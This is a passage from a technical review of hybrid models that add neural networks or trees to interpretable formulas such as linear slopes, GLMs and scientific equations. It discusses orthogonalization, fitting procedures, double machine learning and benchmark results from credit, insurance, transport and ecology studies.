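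The structured part also has a clearer role when the network takes different inputs. For example, a model of apartment prices might have a slope for the number of bedrooms and a network that takes only photographs. Without orthogonalization, the slope is the difference in predicted price per extra bedroom between apartments whose photographs contribute equally to the prediction. With orthogonalization, the slope also includes any part of the photographs' contribution that rises or falls with the number of bedrooms. Which slope is more useful depends on the question. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps both kinds of effect in the model and refits the last layer together with the tabular features. It refits on separate rows because using the network's training rows gives biased estimates.

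*Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* tested such a model on 3,504 Airbnb apartments in Munich, using photographs, written descriptions and tabular features. The correlation between predicted and actual prices on the test data was 0.64 for the structured part alone, 0.63 for the full model without orthogonalization and 0.67 with it. The paper attributes the improvement to regularization, meaning that orthogonalization kept the network from overfitting. The evidence for this is weak, since the test set had only about 350 apartments and each correlation has a margin of error larger than the differences between them. The orthogonalized model also fitted the training data better (a correlation of 0.84 against 0.76), whereas regularization normally makes the training fit worse.

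### Six small benchmarks

The most direct comparison of the two corrections is Rügamer's benchmark on six public datasets of 308 to 1,503 rows. It averages each score over ten random train-test splits. The structured part is additive, and the ranges in the table cover a large and a small version of each network. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Additive model alone | Network alone | Combined, orthogonalized during training | Combined, orthogonalized after training |
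|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 119 | 22–23 | 113–115 | 6–14 |
| Concrete strength | 7.1 | 5.0–7.0 | 7.2 | 4.9–6.3 |
| Diabetes progression | 140 | 58–63 | 120–130 | 57 |
| Energy use | 3.4 | 3.2–3.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yacht resistance | 3.0 | 2.0–2.8 | 2.9 | 1.9–2.3 |

On Energy and Forest Fires, the methods hardly differ. On the other four datasets, the model orthogonalized during training is about as accurate as the additive model alone. Rügamer confirms that on Airfoil the network's contribution had shrunk almost to zero. Orthogonalization after training avoids this, and on Airfoil the combined model seems far more accurate than the network alone, with a mean squared error of 6 to 14 compared with 22 to 23.

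The Airfoil scores are less informative than they look. The outcome is a sound level that averages about 125 decibels with a standard deviation of about 7, so always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of about 48. The additive model's error is much higher, at 119. Leaving out interactions can't explain this, because an additive model could predict the average using only its constant term.

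The most likely explanation is that training stopped before the model had learned even the average level of the outcome. Diabetes, the other dataset on which the additive model does very badly, also has an outcome far from zero, averaging about 152 with a standard deviation of about 77. Rügamer labels all the scores as mean squared errors, but a mean squared error of 57 on Diabetes would imply an R² of 0.99, which is implausible for these data. The scores are probably root mean squared errors. If so, always predicting the average would score about 77 on Diabetes and 7 on Airfoil, and the additive model does worse than that on both datasets.

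An earlier result also suggests that orthogonalization during training does not always fail on Airfoil. In *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression*, a model trained this way had an average negative log-score of 3.11 on this dataset, slightly better than the 3.17 of a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method. If the model's errors are roughly normal, 3.11 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 decibels.

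The way Rügamer chose which results to report is a simpler explanation for the apparent advantage over the plain network. Rügamer tried four network designs and reported the best setting for each method and dataset. This makes every method look slightly better than it is, and on Airfoil the published choices aren't the best ones. The paper's appendix lists the full results, so we can compare models with the same network design. The table shows the two designs with 200 units per layer.

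| Dataset | One hidden layer: network alone | One hidden layer: combined | Two hidden layers: network alone | Two hidden layers: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 22 | 14 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Concrete strength | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes progression | 63 | 57 | 68 | 67 |
| Energy use | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Forest fires | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Yacht resistance | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

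With two hidden layers, the advantage on Airfoil disappeared. The pattern was similar for the smaller networks, which had 20 units per layer. Across both sizes, the combined model did better in 10 of 12 comparisons with one hidden layer. With two, it did better in five, worse in six and equally well in one. The additive part therefore helped networks that were too shallow for the task or hard to train, and made little difference to stronger ones.

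### Predicting forces in the joints from motion sensors

*A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, Liew and colleagues, 2024) applies the same design to data in which every input and outcome is a curve over time. The task is to predict joint moments, the turning forces at joints such as the hip and ankle, from measurements of movement. Laboratories can measure these moments directly, but predicting them from cheap sensors would make them available elsewhere.

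In this setting, each sensor has a weight surface w(s, t) instead of a slope. The surface gives the effect of the sensor's signal at time s on the outcome at time t. The structured part of the prediction at time t sums each sensor's signal over all times s, weighted by its surface, and then adds the results for all sensors. A deep network designed for time series supplies the rest of the prediction.

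On data from runners, with 490 recordings, the combined model was about as accurate as the network. Its median relative RMSE over 12 outcomes was 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the network and 0.36 for an additive model. A larger dataset has 21,787 recordings of people walking on level ground, ramps and stairs. The researchers scored these predictions on a scale like R² and averaged over five joints:

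| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across joints |
|---|---|---|
| Structured part alone | 0.872 | 0.094 |
| Network alone | 0.923 | 0.065 |
| Combined | 0.955 | 0.030 |

Adding the structured part reduced the network's unexplained variation by about 42%, from 0.077 to 0.045. The two models' predictions were very similar for some joints, but the combined model was notably better for the subtalar joint, just below the ankle. This fits the idea that a direct linear connection helps where the network alone has trained poorly. But the scores come from one fixed split of the data, and the standard deviations measure differences between joints, not how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the networks.

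The walking data also show that an uncorrected model can be badly misleading. A linear model alone scores 0.872, so most of the signal is linear. Yet before orthogonalization, the combined model's weight surfaces for a gyroscope on the lower leg showed no effect, because the network had captured it, and a reader would have concluded that the sensor was irrelevant. After orthogonalization, one of the surfaces showed that higher readings early in the movement go with a lower hip moment during the first half.

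### Curves alongside a transformer

The two parts can also be separated without orthogonalization. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) present NAMformer, which adds one curve per feature to a *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer for tables first converts each feature into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its later layers mix the embeddings, which is how interactions enter the prediction. In NAMformer, a small single-layer network turns each unmixed embedding into a curve, and the model adds all the curves to the transformer's output. The curves require fewer than 5,000 extra weights on each of the datasets where the researchers compared NAMformer with a plain transformer.

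NAMformer randomly leaves out terms of the sum during training, a method called *feature dropout*, to keep the transformer from learning the effects that the curves are meant to capture. When every term except the curve for age is left out, that curve has to predict the outcome by itself. Its best prediction is the average outcome at each age, E[y | age], which Thielmann and colleagues call the marginal effect of age.

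They derive an upper limit on how far a curve can be from this target, but the limit depends on how often dropout removes all the terms except that curve. With eight features and the dropout rate of 0.1 that they used in simulations, this would happen about nine times in a billion if terms drop out independently. To get a useful limit, they assume that the model's loss is spread evenly over the different patterns of dropout. That is a strong assumption, because a single curve will usually predict much worse than the full model.

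The simulations are better evidence. The true function was the sum of one-feature effects plus the product of all the features, and the researchers measured the R² between each fitted curve and the true effect. With nine features, the average R² was 0.30 for a spline model, 0.51 for a neural additive model and 0.76 to 0.83 for NAMformer, depending on how it encoded the features. NAMformer's curves were clearly the most accurate, but they were still far from exact.

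To test whether NAMformer's curves reduce accuracy, Thielmann and colleagues trained it and an ordinary transformer with identical settings on eight datasets, using three encodings, and found no significant differences. When they tuned each model separately, NAMformer did slightly better on six datasets. On the other two, both regression tasks, its mean squared error was 29% and 33% higher than the transformer's. The paper's conclusion that the two models perform identically is therefore a little too strong.

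Thielmann and colleagues also rank NAMformer first among interpretable models, ahead of pairwise boosted models. This comparison is hard to interpret because NAMformer contains an unrestricted transformer and most of the other models don't. The researchers don't measure how much the curves contribute to NAMformer's predictions.

As with the corrected slopes, a user could get the curves more simply. For example, averaging the outcome at each age, with some smoothing, estimates E[y | age] directly from the data. If age and income are correlated, the age curve includes part of the effect of income, and the income curve includes part of the effect of age. Adding the curves counts the shared part twice, so the transformer has to cancel the excess.

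### When do the coefficients describe the whole model?

An identifiable coefficient can still give a poor account of the model, because the network may contribute most of the variation in its predictions. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, address this problem in models of credit risk. Their model, findr, adds a logistic regression to a neural network on the log-odds scale and orthogonalizes the network during training. They propose three measures of how well the coefficients describe the full model:

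- The *explained variability ratio* is the variance of the structured part divided by the variance of the full log-odds.
- The *decision disagreement rate* is the share of applicants for whom the structured part and the full model fall on different sides of a 50% predicted risk of default.
- The *counterfactual sign error rate* is calculated for each feature. It is the share of applicants for whom a small change in the direction that the coefficient associates with higher risk actually lowers the full model's predicted risk.

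The earlier three-case example illustrates all of them if we treat its predictions as log-odds. After the correction, the linear part is −3, 0 and 3, with a variance of 6, and the predictions are −2, −2 and 4, with a variance of 8, so the explained variability ratio is 0.75. The cutoff is a risk of 50%, or log-odds of 0, and a case on the cutoff counts as a predicted default. The linear part therefore predicts a default for the middle case and the full model does not, so they disagree on one case in three.

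For the last measure, the sign error rate, suppose the remainder follows the curve 3x² − 2, which passes through its three values. Raising x from −1 to −0.5 then lowers the prediction from −2 to −2.75, although the coefficient of 3 implies it should rise. In the other two cases the prediction moves in the expected direction, so this rate is also one in three.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues first checked the measures on simulated data. When the true log-odds were linear, the explained variability ratio was 1.000 and the other two measures were zero, so the network added nothing. When the true log-odds included curves and interactions, the ratio fell to 0.556, and 12% of decisions differed between the structured part and the full model.

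They then tested findr on eight public credit datasets. The model can penalize differences between the scores of younger and older applicants, but the table gives results without this penalty. The last column shows the highest sign error rate of any feature.

| Dataset | Logistic regression (AUC) | Network (AUC) | findr (AUC) | Explained variability ratio | Decisions that differ | Highest sign error rate |
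|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit default | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.527 | 8.4% | 47.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.399 | 3.4% | 21.5% |
| South German credit | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.957 | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| Vehicle loans | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.805 | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| MyHome loans | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.616 | 0.935 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Thomas loans | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 0.981 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
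| UK credit | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.749 | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.587 | 0.946 | 2.8% | 4.4% |

The AUC of findr is within 0.007 of the network's on every dataset, higher on four and lower on four, so orthogonalization during training did not visibly reduce accuracy here. It may have avoided the problems in Rügamer's benchmark because a linear part needs far fewer columns than a set of spline curves, and because Medina-Olivares and colleagues tuned the batch size along with the other settings.

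Experiments with a fairness penalty gave some evidence that the linear part can make training more reliable. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the plain network's AUC on vehicle loans fell to 0.500, no better than chance, in all ten runs. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.595 and findr 0.611.

The coefficients are least informative on the two datasets where the network improves predictions most. On the Taiwan data, findr achieves about 95% of the network's gain over logistic regression, but its coefficients account for only about half of the variation in the log-odds. For 47% of clients, changing one feature in the direction that should raise the risk, according to its coefficient, lowers it instead, so the coefficient's sign is almost useless for predicting the effect on an individual. On MyHome and Thomas, the coefficients describe the model well, but logistic regression alone is about as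 accurate.

The disagreement rate can be misleading when defaults are rare. Only 4% of applicants in the UK data default, so almost no one has a predicted risk above 50%, and the two parts automatically agree on nearly everyone. The 0.0% disagreement rate is therefore little reassurance, especially since the sign error rate for one feature is 43%. A lender would normally reject applicants at a much lower predicted risk, and the two parts might disagree more often at that cutoff. The same problem affects Give Me Some Credit, where 6.7% of applicants default.

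The study also doesn't include an additive model, so it's unclear whether the network is modeling interactions on the Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit data or mostly fitting curves where logistic regression fits straight lines. If it is mostly fitting curves, an additive model could match findr's accuracy while remaining fully interpretable. Medina-Olivares and colleagues mention that an additive part could replace the linear one, which would show how much of the remainder consists of interactions.

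## Does it matter how the two parts are fitted?

The fitting procedure often has little effect on a hybrid model's predictions, but it can completely change the structured component, even reversing the sign of a coefficient without changing the test error.

Claes and colleagues compared several procedures for fitting their hybrid models, in which s is a formula with unknown parameters, such as a slope. They knew the true formula for the simulated data, so they could check both how well the models predicted and how close s came to that formula.

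### Three fitting procedures

*Sequential fitting* first estimates the formula as if only a constant and noise were added to it, then trains the flexible learner on the residuals. LM+RF, the linear model followed by a forest, works this way. With enough data, this method finds the right formula if the rest of the true function depends only on features outside the formula and those features are independent of the ones inside it. The rest of the function then behaves like noise and averages out.

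*Alternating fitting* starts in the same way but then refits both parts repeatedly. Each round subtracts the flexible learner's output from the outcome, refits the formula to what is left, and updates the learner on the new residuals. A network gets one pass through the training data per round, while trees are refitted from scratch. The formula's parameters can become more precise because subtracting the learner's output removes some of the other variation. However, the procedure is guaranteed to find the right formula only under the same two conditions, and only with unlimited data.

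The third procedure, which Claes and colleagues propose, trains the flexible learner first and uses its *partial dependence*. This is the model's average prediction when we set one feature to a value a in every row and leave the other features as they are:

PD(a) = (1/n) · Σ h(a, zᵢ)

Here h is the trained model and zᵢ stands for the other features of row i. Repeating the calculation for many values of a gives a curve. The procedure fits the formula to this curve instead of to the outcomes, then retrains the learner on the formula's residuals, moves any remaining partial dependence into the formula, and repeats.

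If the rest of the true function depends only on other features, its average is the same for every a, so the curve equals the true formula plus a constant, even if the features aren't independent. But the learner must model the effect of the formula's features well, which is hard with few training rows. In one simulation, this procedure did worse than the others with 30 rows and caught up at about 60.

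### A coefficient with the wrong sign

Claes and colleagues show what can go wrong with only two features:

y = −0.5x₀ + x₁ + noise

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house, y, from its age, x₀, and the quality of its location, x₁. Age lowers the price, but older houses tend to have better locations. The variance of x₀ is 2 and its covariance with x₁ is 2.25. The structured component is a slope for x₀, and the flexible learner uses both features.

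Sequential fitting begins by regressing price on age alone. The expected slope is

−0.5 + 2.25/2 = 0.625

Each extra unit of age comes with an average of 1.125 extra units of location quality, which more than makes up for the direct effect of −0.5. The structured component therefore suggests that age raises the price. The network then learns the residuals, and the errors in the two parts cancel:

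0.625x₀ + (−1.125x₀ + x₁) = −0.5x₀ + x₁

Alternating fitting can get stuck at this point. Subtracting the network's output from the price leaves 0.625x₀ plus noise, so refitting the slope gives 0.625 again. Partial dependence avoids the problem. Setting age to 2 in every row gives an average prediction of −1 plus the mean of x₁, and setting it to 3 gives −1.5 plus the same mean, so the slope is −0.5.

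The researchers tested all three procedures on ten datasets with 50 training rows each. The table gives the mean squared error on test data and the average error in the slope as a percentage of the true slope.

| Procedure | Network: test error | Network: slope error | Boosted trees: test error | Boosted trees: slope error | Forest: test error | Forest: slope error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
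| Sequential | 0.30 | 224% | 0.59 | 224% | 0.53 | 224% |
| Alternating | 0.30 | 187% | 0.57 | 149% | 0.43 | 111% |
| Partial dependence | 0.30 | 26% | 0.56 | 36% | 0.41 | 57% |

With a neural network, all three procedures have the same test error, even though the sequential slope has the wrong sign and the partial-dependence slope is off by only about 0.13. Low test error therefore doesn't show that the structured component is right.

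With the forest, the test error gives some indication that the slope is wrong, because the forest has to cancel the wrong slope with step functions and does this badly. The better a flexible learner corrects the formula's mistakes, the harder they are to detect from the test error.

The slope of 0.625 correctly gives the expected price difference between houses that differ by one unit in age, without holding location fixed, while −0.5 is the difference between houses in equally good locations. Orthogonalization would also give 0.625 here, because regressing even a perfect model's predictions on age alone gives that slope. Orthogonalization makes the slope identifiable, but that slope may not be the one the user wants.

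Partial dependence fails in other situations. Claes and colleagues also simulated physical systems that change over time, and compared partial dependence with *joint fitting*, which updates the parameters of the formula and the network together. In a damped pendulum, the formula and the rest of the function depend on different variables. Partial dependence recovered the formula almost perfectly, and unpenalized joint fitting did much worse. In a reaction-diffusion system, which describes two chemicals that spread and react, both parts depend on the same variables, and the formula's squared error was about 140 times as large with partial dependence as with joint fitting.

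### What a correct formula does for accuracy

A formula with the right shape can make predictions far more accurate, whichever procedure is used to fit it. Claes and colleagues used the artificial ten-feature problem from the tests of local linear forests, with new parameter values for each of ten datasets. They gave the hybrid models the form of its interaction term, θ₀ sin(θ₁x₀x₁), but not the values of θ₀ and θ₁. The table shows mean squared errors after training on 300 rows. The noise has a variance of 1, so no model can have an expected error below 1.

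| Flexible learner | Alone | Sequential | Alternating | Partial dependence | Formula known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.62 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| Boosted trees | 3.43 | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Random forest | 5.58 | 2.11 | 2.03 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

The forest's error falls from 5.58 to between 2.03 and 2.16, which removes about three quarters of its avoidable error. The hybrid models are about as accurate as models given the exact formula. The gain is larger than in the earlier tests of linear terms, probably because the formula supplies an interaction that trees would otherwise have to learn from a few hundred rows.

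The features in this problem are independent, which suits sequential fitting. When the researchers made them correlated, the error was 6.70 for the forest alone, 3.78 with sequential fitting, 3.24 with partial dependence and 3.06 with alternating fitting. A badly estimated formula can therefore reduce the accuracy gain, although even the sequential model was much more accurate than the forest alone.

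The model with the lowest test error did not always have the most accurate formula. On the correlated data, a network with alternating fitting had a lower test error than partial dependence (1.95 compared with 2.24), but its formula had a higher squared error (0.49 compared with 0.17).

### Beyond the range of the training data

On real data, nobody knows the correct formula. Claes and colleagues used a simple guess, a straight line in one important feature, to predict the output of a power plant and the strength of concrete. They trained each model on 100 rows and tested it on two sets of data. One came from the same range of outcomes as the training data. The other was the quarter of the dataset with the lowest outcomes, which they had left out of training. The table gives mean squared errors, with outcomes rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

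| Model | Power plant, same range | Power plant, lower range | Concrete, same range | Concrete, lower range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest alone | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.89 |
| Line + forest, sequential | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| Line + forest, alternating | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Line + forest, partial dependence | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Network alone | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
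| Line + network, partial dependence | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The line has little effect within the training range, but it helps the forest a lot below that range, where the forest can't extrapolate by itself. With partial dependence, the forest's error there on the power-plant data falls from 0.99 to 0.08, which is about the same as its error within the training range.

These results depend on the trend continuing beyond the training data. In Bühlmann's simulation, a line with a distorted slope made the errors much larger. Claes and colleagues also used a forest trained on the full dataset to choose the feature for the line. That dataset included the low outcomes, which a real user wouldn't have. They don't explain why partial dependence extrapolates so much better than the other procedures, and because the true slopes are unknown, its low errors don't show that its slopes are correct.

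### Giving the two parts separate features

A more direct way to protect the formula is to remove its features from the flexible learner's inputs. If r doesn't receive age, it can't absorb or cancel a trend in age, and the slope becomes identifiable unless the other features determine age exactly.

In the house-price example, separating the features worked well with alternating fitting. The network's slope error fell from 187% to 16%, and its test error stayed about the same, at 0.31. Sequential fitting still gave the wrong slope, because it estimates the slope before fitting the network. Its test error also rose from 0.30 to 0.74, since the network could no longer cancel the mistake. Separating the features can therefore make a previously hidden error in the formula show up as lower accuracy.

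The price is that the whole model now has a restricted form. If x_k contains the formula's features and x_a the others, the model is

f(x) = s(x_k) + r(x_a)

The formula must capture the entire effect of its own features, and no feature in x_k can interact with one in x_a. The argument that adding a structured component doesn't narrow the model depends on r keeping all the features, so it no longer applies. In another simulation by Claes and colleagues, the true function was 0.2x₀² + sin(1.5x₀) + x₁, and the formula included only the squared term. Removing x₀ from the network raised the test error from about 0.35 to between 0.54 and 0.59, because nothing in the model could then represent the sine term.

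Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, give an example from ecology in which sharing a feature leads to a wrong scientific conclusion. Plants and soil organisms release more carbon dioxide when it is warmer, and a common formula for this is

respiration = base rate × Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

Here T is the temperature, T_ref is a reference temperature, and Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration grows for each 10-degree rise in temperature. A network estimates the base rate from other measurements. If the network also receives the temperature, it can multiply the base rate by c^((T − T_ref)/10) for any positive c. Dividing Q₁₀ by c then leaves every prediction the same.

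In simulations with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, joint fitting gave average estimates between 2.1 and 2.3 when temperature was one of the network's inputs, and more data hardly helped. The starting value and the training method kept the estimates in a limited range, which a researcher who repeated the fit could mistake for evidence that the estimate was reliable. Without temperature as an input, the estimates approached 1.5 as the sample grew.

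### Predicting how people travel

Transport researchers use *discrete-choice models* to predict which option a person will pick, such as car or train. The model gives each option a score, called its utility, and the probability of choosing option i is

exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the utility of option i and the sum runs over all the options. In the standard version, the multinomial logit, utility is a weighted sum of features such as travel time and cost. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, add a neural network to this sum but give it only features that the weighted sum doesn't use.

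They tested the idea on 100 simulated datasets in which three features had linear effects and two others affected choices only through their product. The table shows the average error for two of the linear coefficients. The last column gives the log-likelihood on test data, where values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Error of first coefficient | Error of second coefficient | Test log-likelihood |
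|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | 6% | 14% | −94 |
| Ordinary logit | 27% | 27% | −123 |
| Logit + network, shared features | 60% | 74% | −108 |
| Logit + network, separate features | 7% | 15% | −97 |

Sharing features between the two parts gave better predictions than the ordinary logit but much worse coefficients. Separating the features improved both the predictions and the coefficients. But the simulation favors separation, because the network received exactly the two features that interact with each other, and neither interacts with the rest. When a feature in the sum was correlated with one in the network, the coefficients remained nearly as accurate as those from the true formula up to a correlation of 0.4, and better than the ordinary logit's up to 0.8.

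The researchers then used a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train in Switzerland. Their best model kept only time, cost and frequency of service in the weighted sum and gave the other features to the network. Its test log-likelihood was −1,108, better than the ordinary logit's −1,433.

The combined model also gives a lower *value of time*, the amount that travelers would pay to save a minute. The paper lists 0.52 for the logit and 0.94 for the combined model, but these are the cost coefficient divided by the time coefficient. The usual definition is the inverse, which gives 1.93 and 1.06 francs per minute, or about 116 and 64 francs per hour. A planner who used the combined model would therefore value a faster train much less. The true value of time is unknown, so the combined model's better predictions alone can't show that its lower figure is correct.

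The model also assumes that the value of time is the same for everyone. Income affects the utilities through the network, but it can't change the weight on cost, because cost appears only in the weighted sum. If richer travelers care less about cost, the model can't represent that difference.

The best division of features was different on a smaller survey with 1,089 training rows. A model with only time, cost and distance in the weighted sum overfitted, while one that kept the full expert formula and gave the network only extra features predicted well. With little data, a larger structured component can keep the model from fitting noise.

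### Correcting an insurance formula

Insurers often predict claims with a *generalized linear model*, or GLM, which passes a weighted sum through a link function. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) credits Wüthrich and Schelldorfer with the *combined actuarial neural network*, or CANN, which adds a neural-network correction to a GLM. Unlike the travel model, it usually gives both parts the same features. For the number of claims, the prediction is

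exp(b·x + r(x)) = exp(b·x) × exp(r(x))

so the network multiplies the GLM's prediction by a correction factor. An output of 0.1 from the network, for example, raises the expected number of claims by about 10.5%.

In the procedure from *Yes, we CANN!* (Wüthrich and Merz, 2018), the insurer first fits the GLM as usual. Training of the combined model then starts from the GLM's coefficients, with the weights of the network's last layer set to zero. The combined model therefore starts out identical to the GLM, and training adjusts it to capture patterns that the GLM missed. If training doesn't improve the model substantially, the insurer should keep the GLM.

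Wüthrich (2019), in slides also titled *Yes, we CANN!*, applied the method to 678,013 French car-insurance records. On test data, the Poisson deviance (an error measure for counts, multiplied here by 100) was 33.861 for a model that predicts the same claim rate for everyone, 32.149 for the GLM and 31.566 for the combined model. Adding the network therefore increased the GLM's improvement over the constant-rate model by about a third. Wüthrich estimates that even the true model would score about 30.3 when claims are this rare, so most of the remaining error is chance. The slides give no score for a plain network on these data, so they don't show whether the GLM part affects accuracy.

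The insurer can train the GLM coefficients along with the network or freeze them. If they are trained together, the coefficients aren't identifiable, because the network can produce the same trends. Freezing them amounts to sequential fitting. A reversed sign is less likely than in the house-price example, because the GLM contains all the features, and a regression on both age and location gives the correct slope of −0.5. Curved effects or interactions that the GLM leaves out may still bias the coefficients. Even accurate coefficients describe only the GLM's factor, not the network's correction.

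A GLM fitted with the standard link predicts exactly as many claims in total as the training data contain, but adding a network trained in the usual way removes this useful property. Wüthrich restores it by refitting the network's last layer as a GLM while keeping the original coefficients fixed.

Some actuaries use the network to improve the GLM rather than replace it. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) trains a CANN and ranks the interactions it has learned to find ones missing from the GLM. The paper notes that such networks can't yet replace insurers' GLMs in production, partly because they are hard to interpret. An insurer that adds a few of these interactions to its GLM can still interpret the whole model.

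### Keeping the flexible part small or simple

When the two parts must share features, another option is to penalize the size of the network's output. Among divisions that give the same predictions, the fitting procedure then selects the one in which the formula accounts for as much of the prediction as possible. This determines the division but doesn't guarantee the right coefficient. In the house-price example, the smallest possible network output is again the residual from regressing price on age, so a weak penalty would give a slope of 0.625.

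*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) tries a different rule that also works when the formula and network aren't simply added together. A network that has to compensate for a wrong scientific parameter may need very finely tuned weights, so small changes to them would sharply increase the error. The method therefore steers training toward solutions that still work when the weights change a little. At each training step, it moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the error, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights.

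The table compares ordinary training, training with a penalty on the network's contribution, and one version of the new method. Both errors are root mean squared errors.

| Task | Error | Ordinary training | Penalty | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum | Parameter | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| | Prediction | 0.091 | 0.431 | 0.082 |
| Simulated reaction-diffusion | Parameter | 0.00093 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
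| | Prediction | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Real wind tunnel | Parameter | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| | Prediction | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

In the wind tunnel, the parameter error falls by 97% and the prediction error by only 4%. For the reaction-diffusion system, the penalty makes the parameter far more accurate without changing the prediction error. In the most extreme case, the pendulum, the model with the best parameter estimate makes by far the worst predictions. Takeishi suggests that a user could fix the parameter first and then retrain the network to recover accuracy.

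The new method estimated the parameter more accurately than ordinary training in all three tasks, although its predictions for the reaction-diffusion system were slightly worse. It assumes that the right parameter leaves the network something simple to learn, which Takeishi acknowledges isn't necessarily true. The true parameter for the wind-tunnel task is also unknown, so the error there is the difference from a value suggested by the researchers who published the data.

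### Estimating one coefficient with a valid interval

Sometimes a user needs only one coefficient and wants to know how uncertain it is. Economists often write this problem as a *partially linear model*:

y = θd + g(x) + noise

Here d is the feature of interest, x contains the other features, g is an unknown function, and θ is the coefficient to estimate. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, build on a method that Robinson published in 1988, called *partialling out*:

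1. Predict y from x with a flexible learner, and keep the residuals ỹ.
2. Predict d from x in the same way, and keep the residuals d̃.
3. Regress ỹ on d̃:

θ̂ = Σ d̃ᵢỹᵢ / Σ d̃ᵢ²

In the house-price example, d is age and x is location. The average price at a given location is −0.5 times the average age there, plus the effect of the location. Subtracting this average from the price removes the effect of the location:

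y − E[y | x₁] = −0.5(x₀ − E[x₀ | x₁]) + noise

The regression therefore gives −0.5. It compares houses that are older or newer than expected for their location. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that if all the relationships are linear, partialling out gives exactly the same coefficient as an ordinary regression on both features.

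Estimating g with a forest, subtracting it from y, and regressing the result on d can give a biased coefficient. Flexible learners smooth out or shrink some of the true pattern to avoid fitting noise, and if d is related to x, the part of g that the forest misses can end up in the coefficient. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated this with a very smooth g that should have been easy for a forest, and the estimates were still badly biased. With partialling out, they were centered close to the true value.

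The second prediction helps because the bias now depends on the error in predicting d multiplied by the error in estimating g. Suppose there are 10,000 rows, both errors are about 0.05, and the noise in both d and y has a variance of 1. The product of the errors is about 0.0025, well below the coefficient's standard error of about 0.01. Without the second prediction, the bias could be around 0.05, five times the standard error.

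*Double machine learning* combines this idea with *cross-fitting*. The analyst splits the rows into parts and computes the residuals in each part with learners trained on the others. Otherwise, a learner that had fitted the noise in a row would make that row's residual too small, which can bias the coefficient again. With cross-fitting, and if both learners are accurate enough, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around θ. An approximate 95% interval is then θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

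standard error = √[ Σ d̃ᵢ²(ỹᵢ − θ̂d̃ᵢ)² ] / Σ d̃ᵢ²

Cohrs and colleagues used double machine learning to estimate Q₁₀. Taking logarithms turns the respiration formula into a partially linear model with θ = log Q₁₀. On measurements from an Austrian site, the method gave an average Q₁₀ of about 1.41 whether it used forests or networks, in line with an earlier estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1. Joint fitting gave about 1.3 when temperature was not an input to the network and 2.8 when it was. At 2.8, a temperature rise of 10 degrees would nearly triple respiration instead of increasing it by about 40%.

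In the simulations, double machine learning was also less sensitive to *dropout*, a common method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. With small samples, dropout made joint fitting overestimate Q₁₀ substantially, even when temperature wasn't an input to the network, but it barely affected double machine learning.

To turn the result into a full hybrid model, Cohrs and colleagues fix Q₁₀ at its estimate, divide the measured respiration by the temperature factor, and train a new network to predict what remains. This network can use temperature as an input without changing Q₁₀, which is now fixed. But it may add to or cancel part of the formula's temperature effect, so Q₁₀ may not necessarily describe the full effect of temperature on the model's predictions.

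The interval covers sampling error but not mistakes in the assumptions. To interpret θ as a causal effect, the analyst must include every feature that affects both d and y. Including a feature that lies between cause and effect changes what the estimate means. For example, temperature affects humidity, which affects respiration, so if humidity is included, Q₁₀ leaves out this indirect effect. Estimating θ also requires some variation in d that x can't predict. If location determined the age of a house exactly, all the residuals d̃ would be zero and θ could not be estimated.

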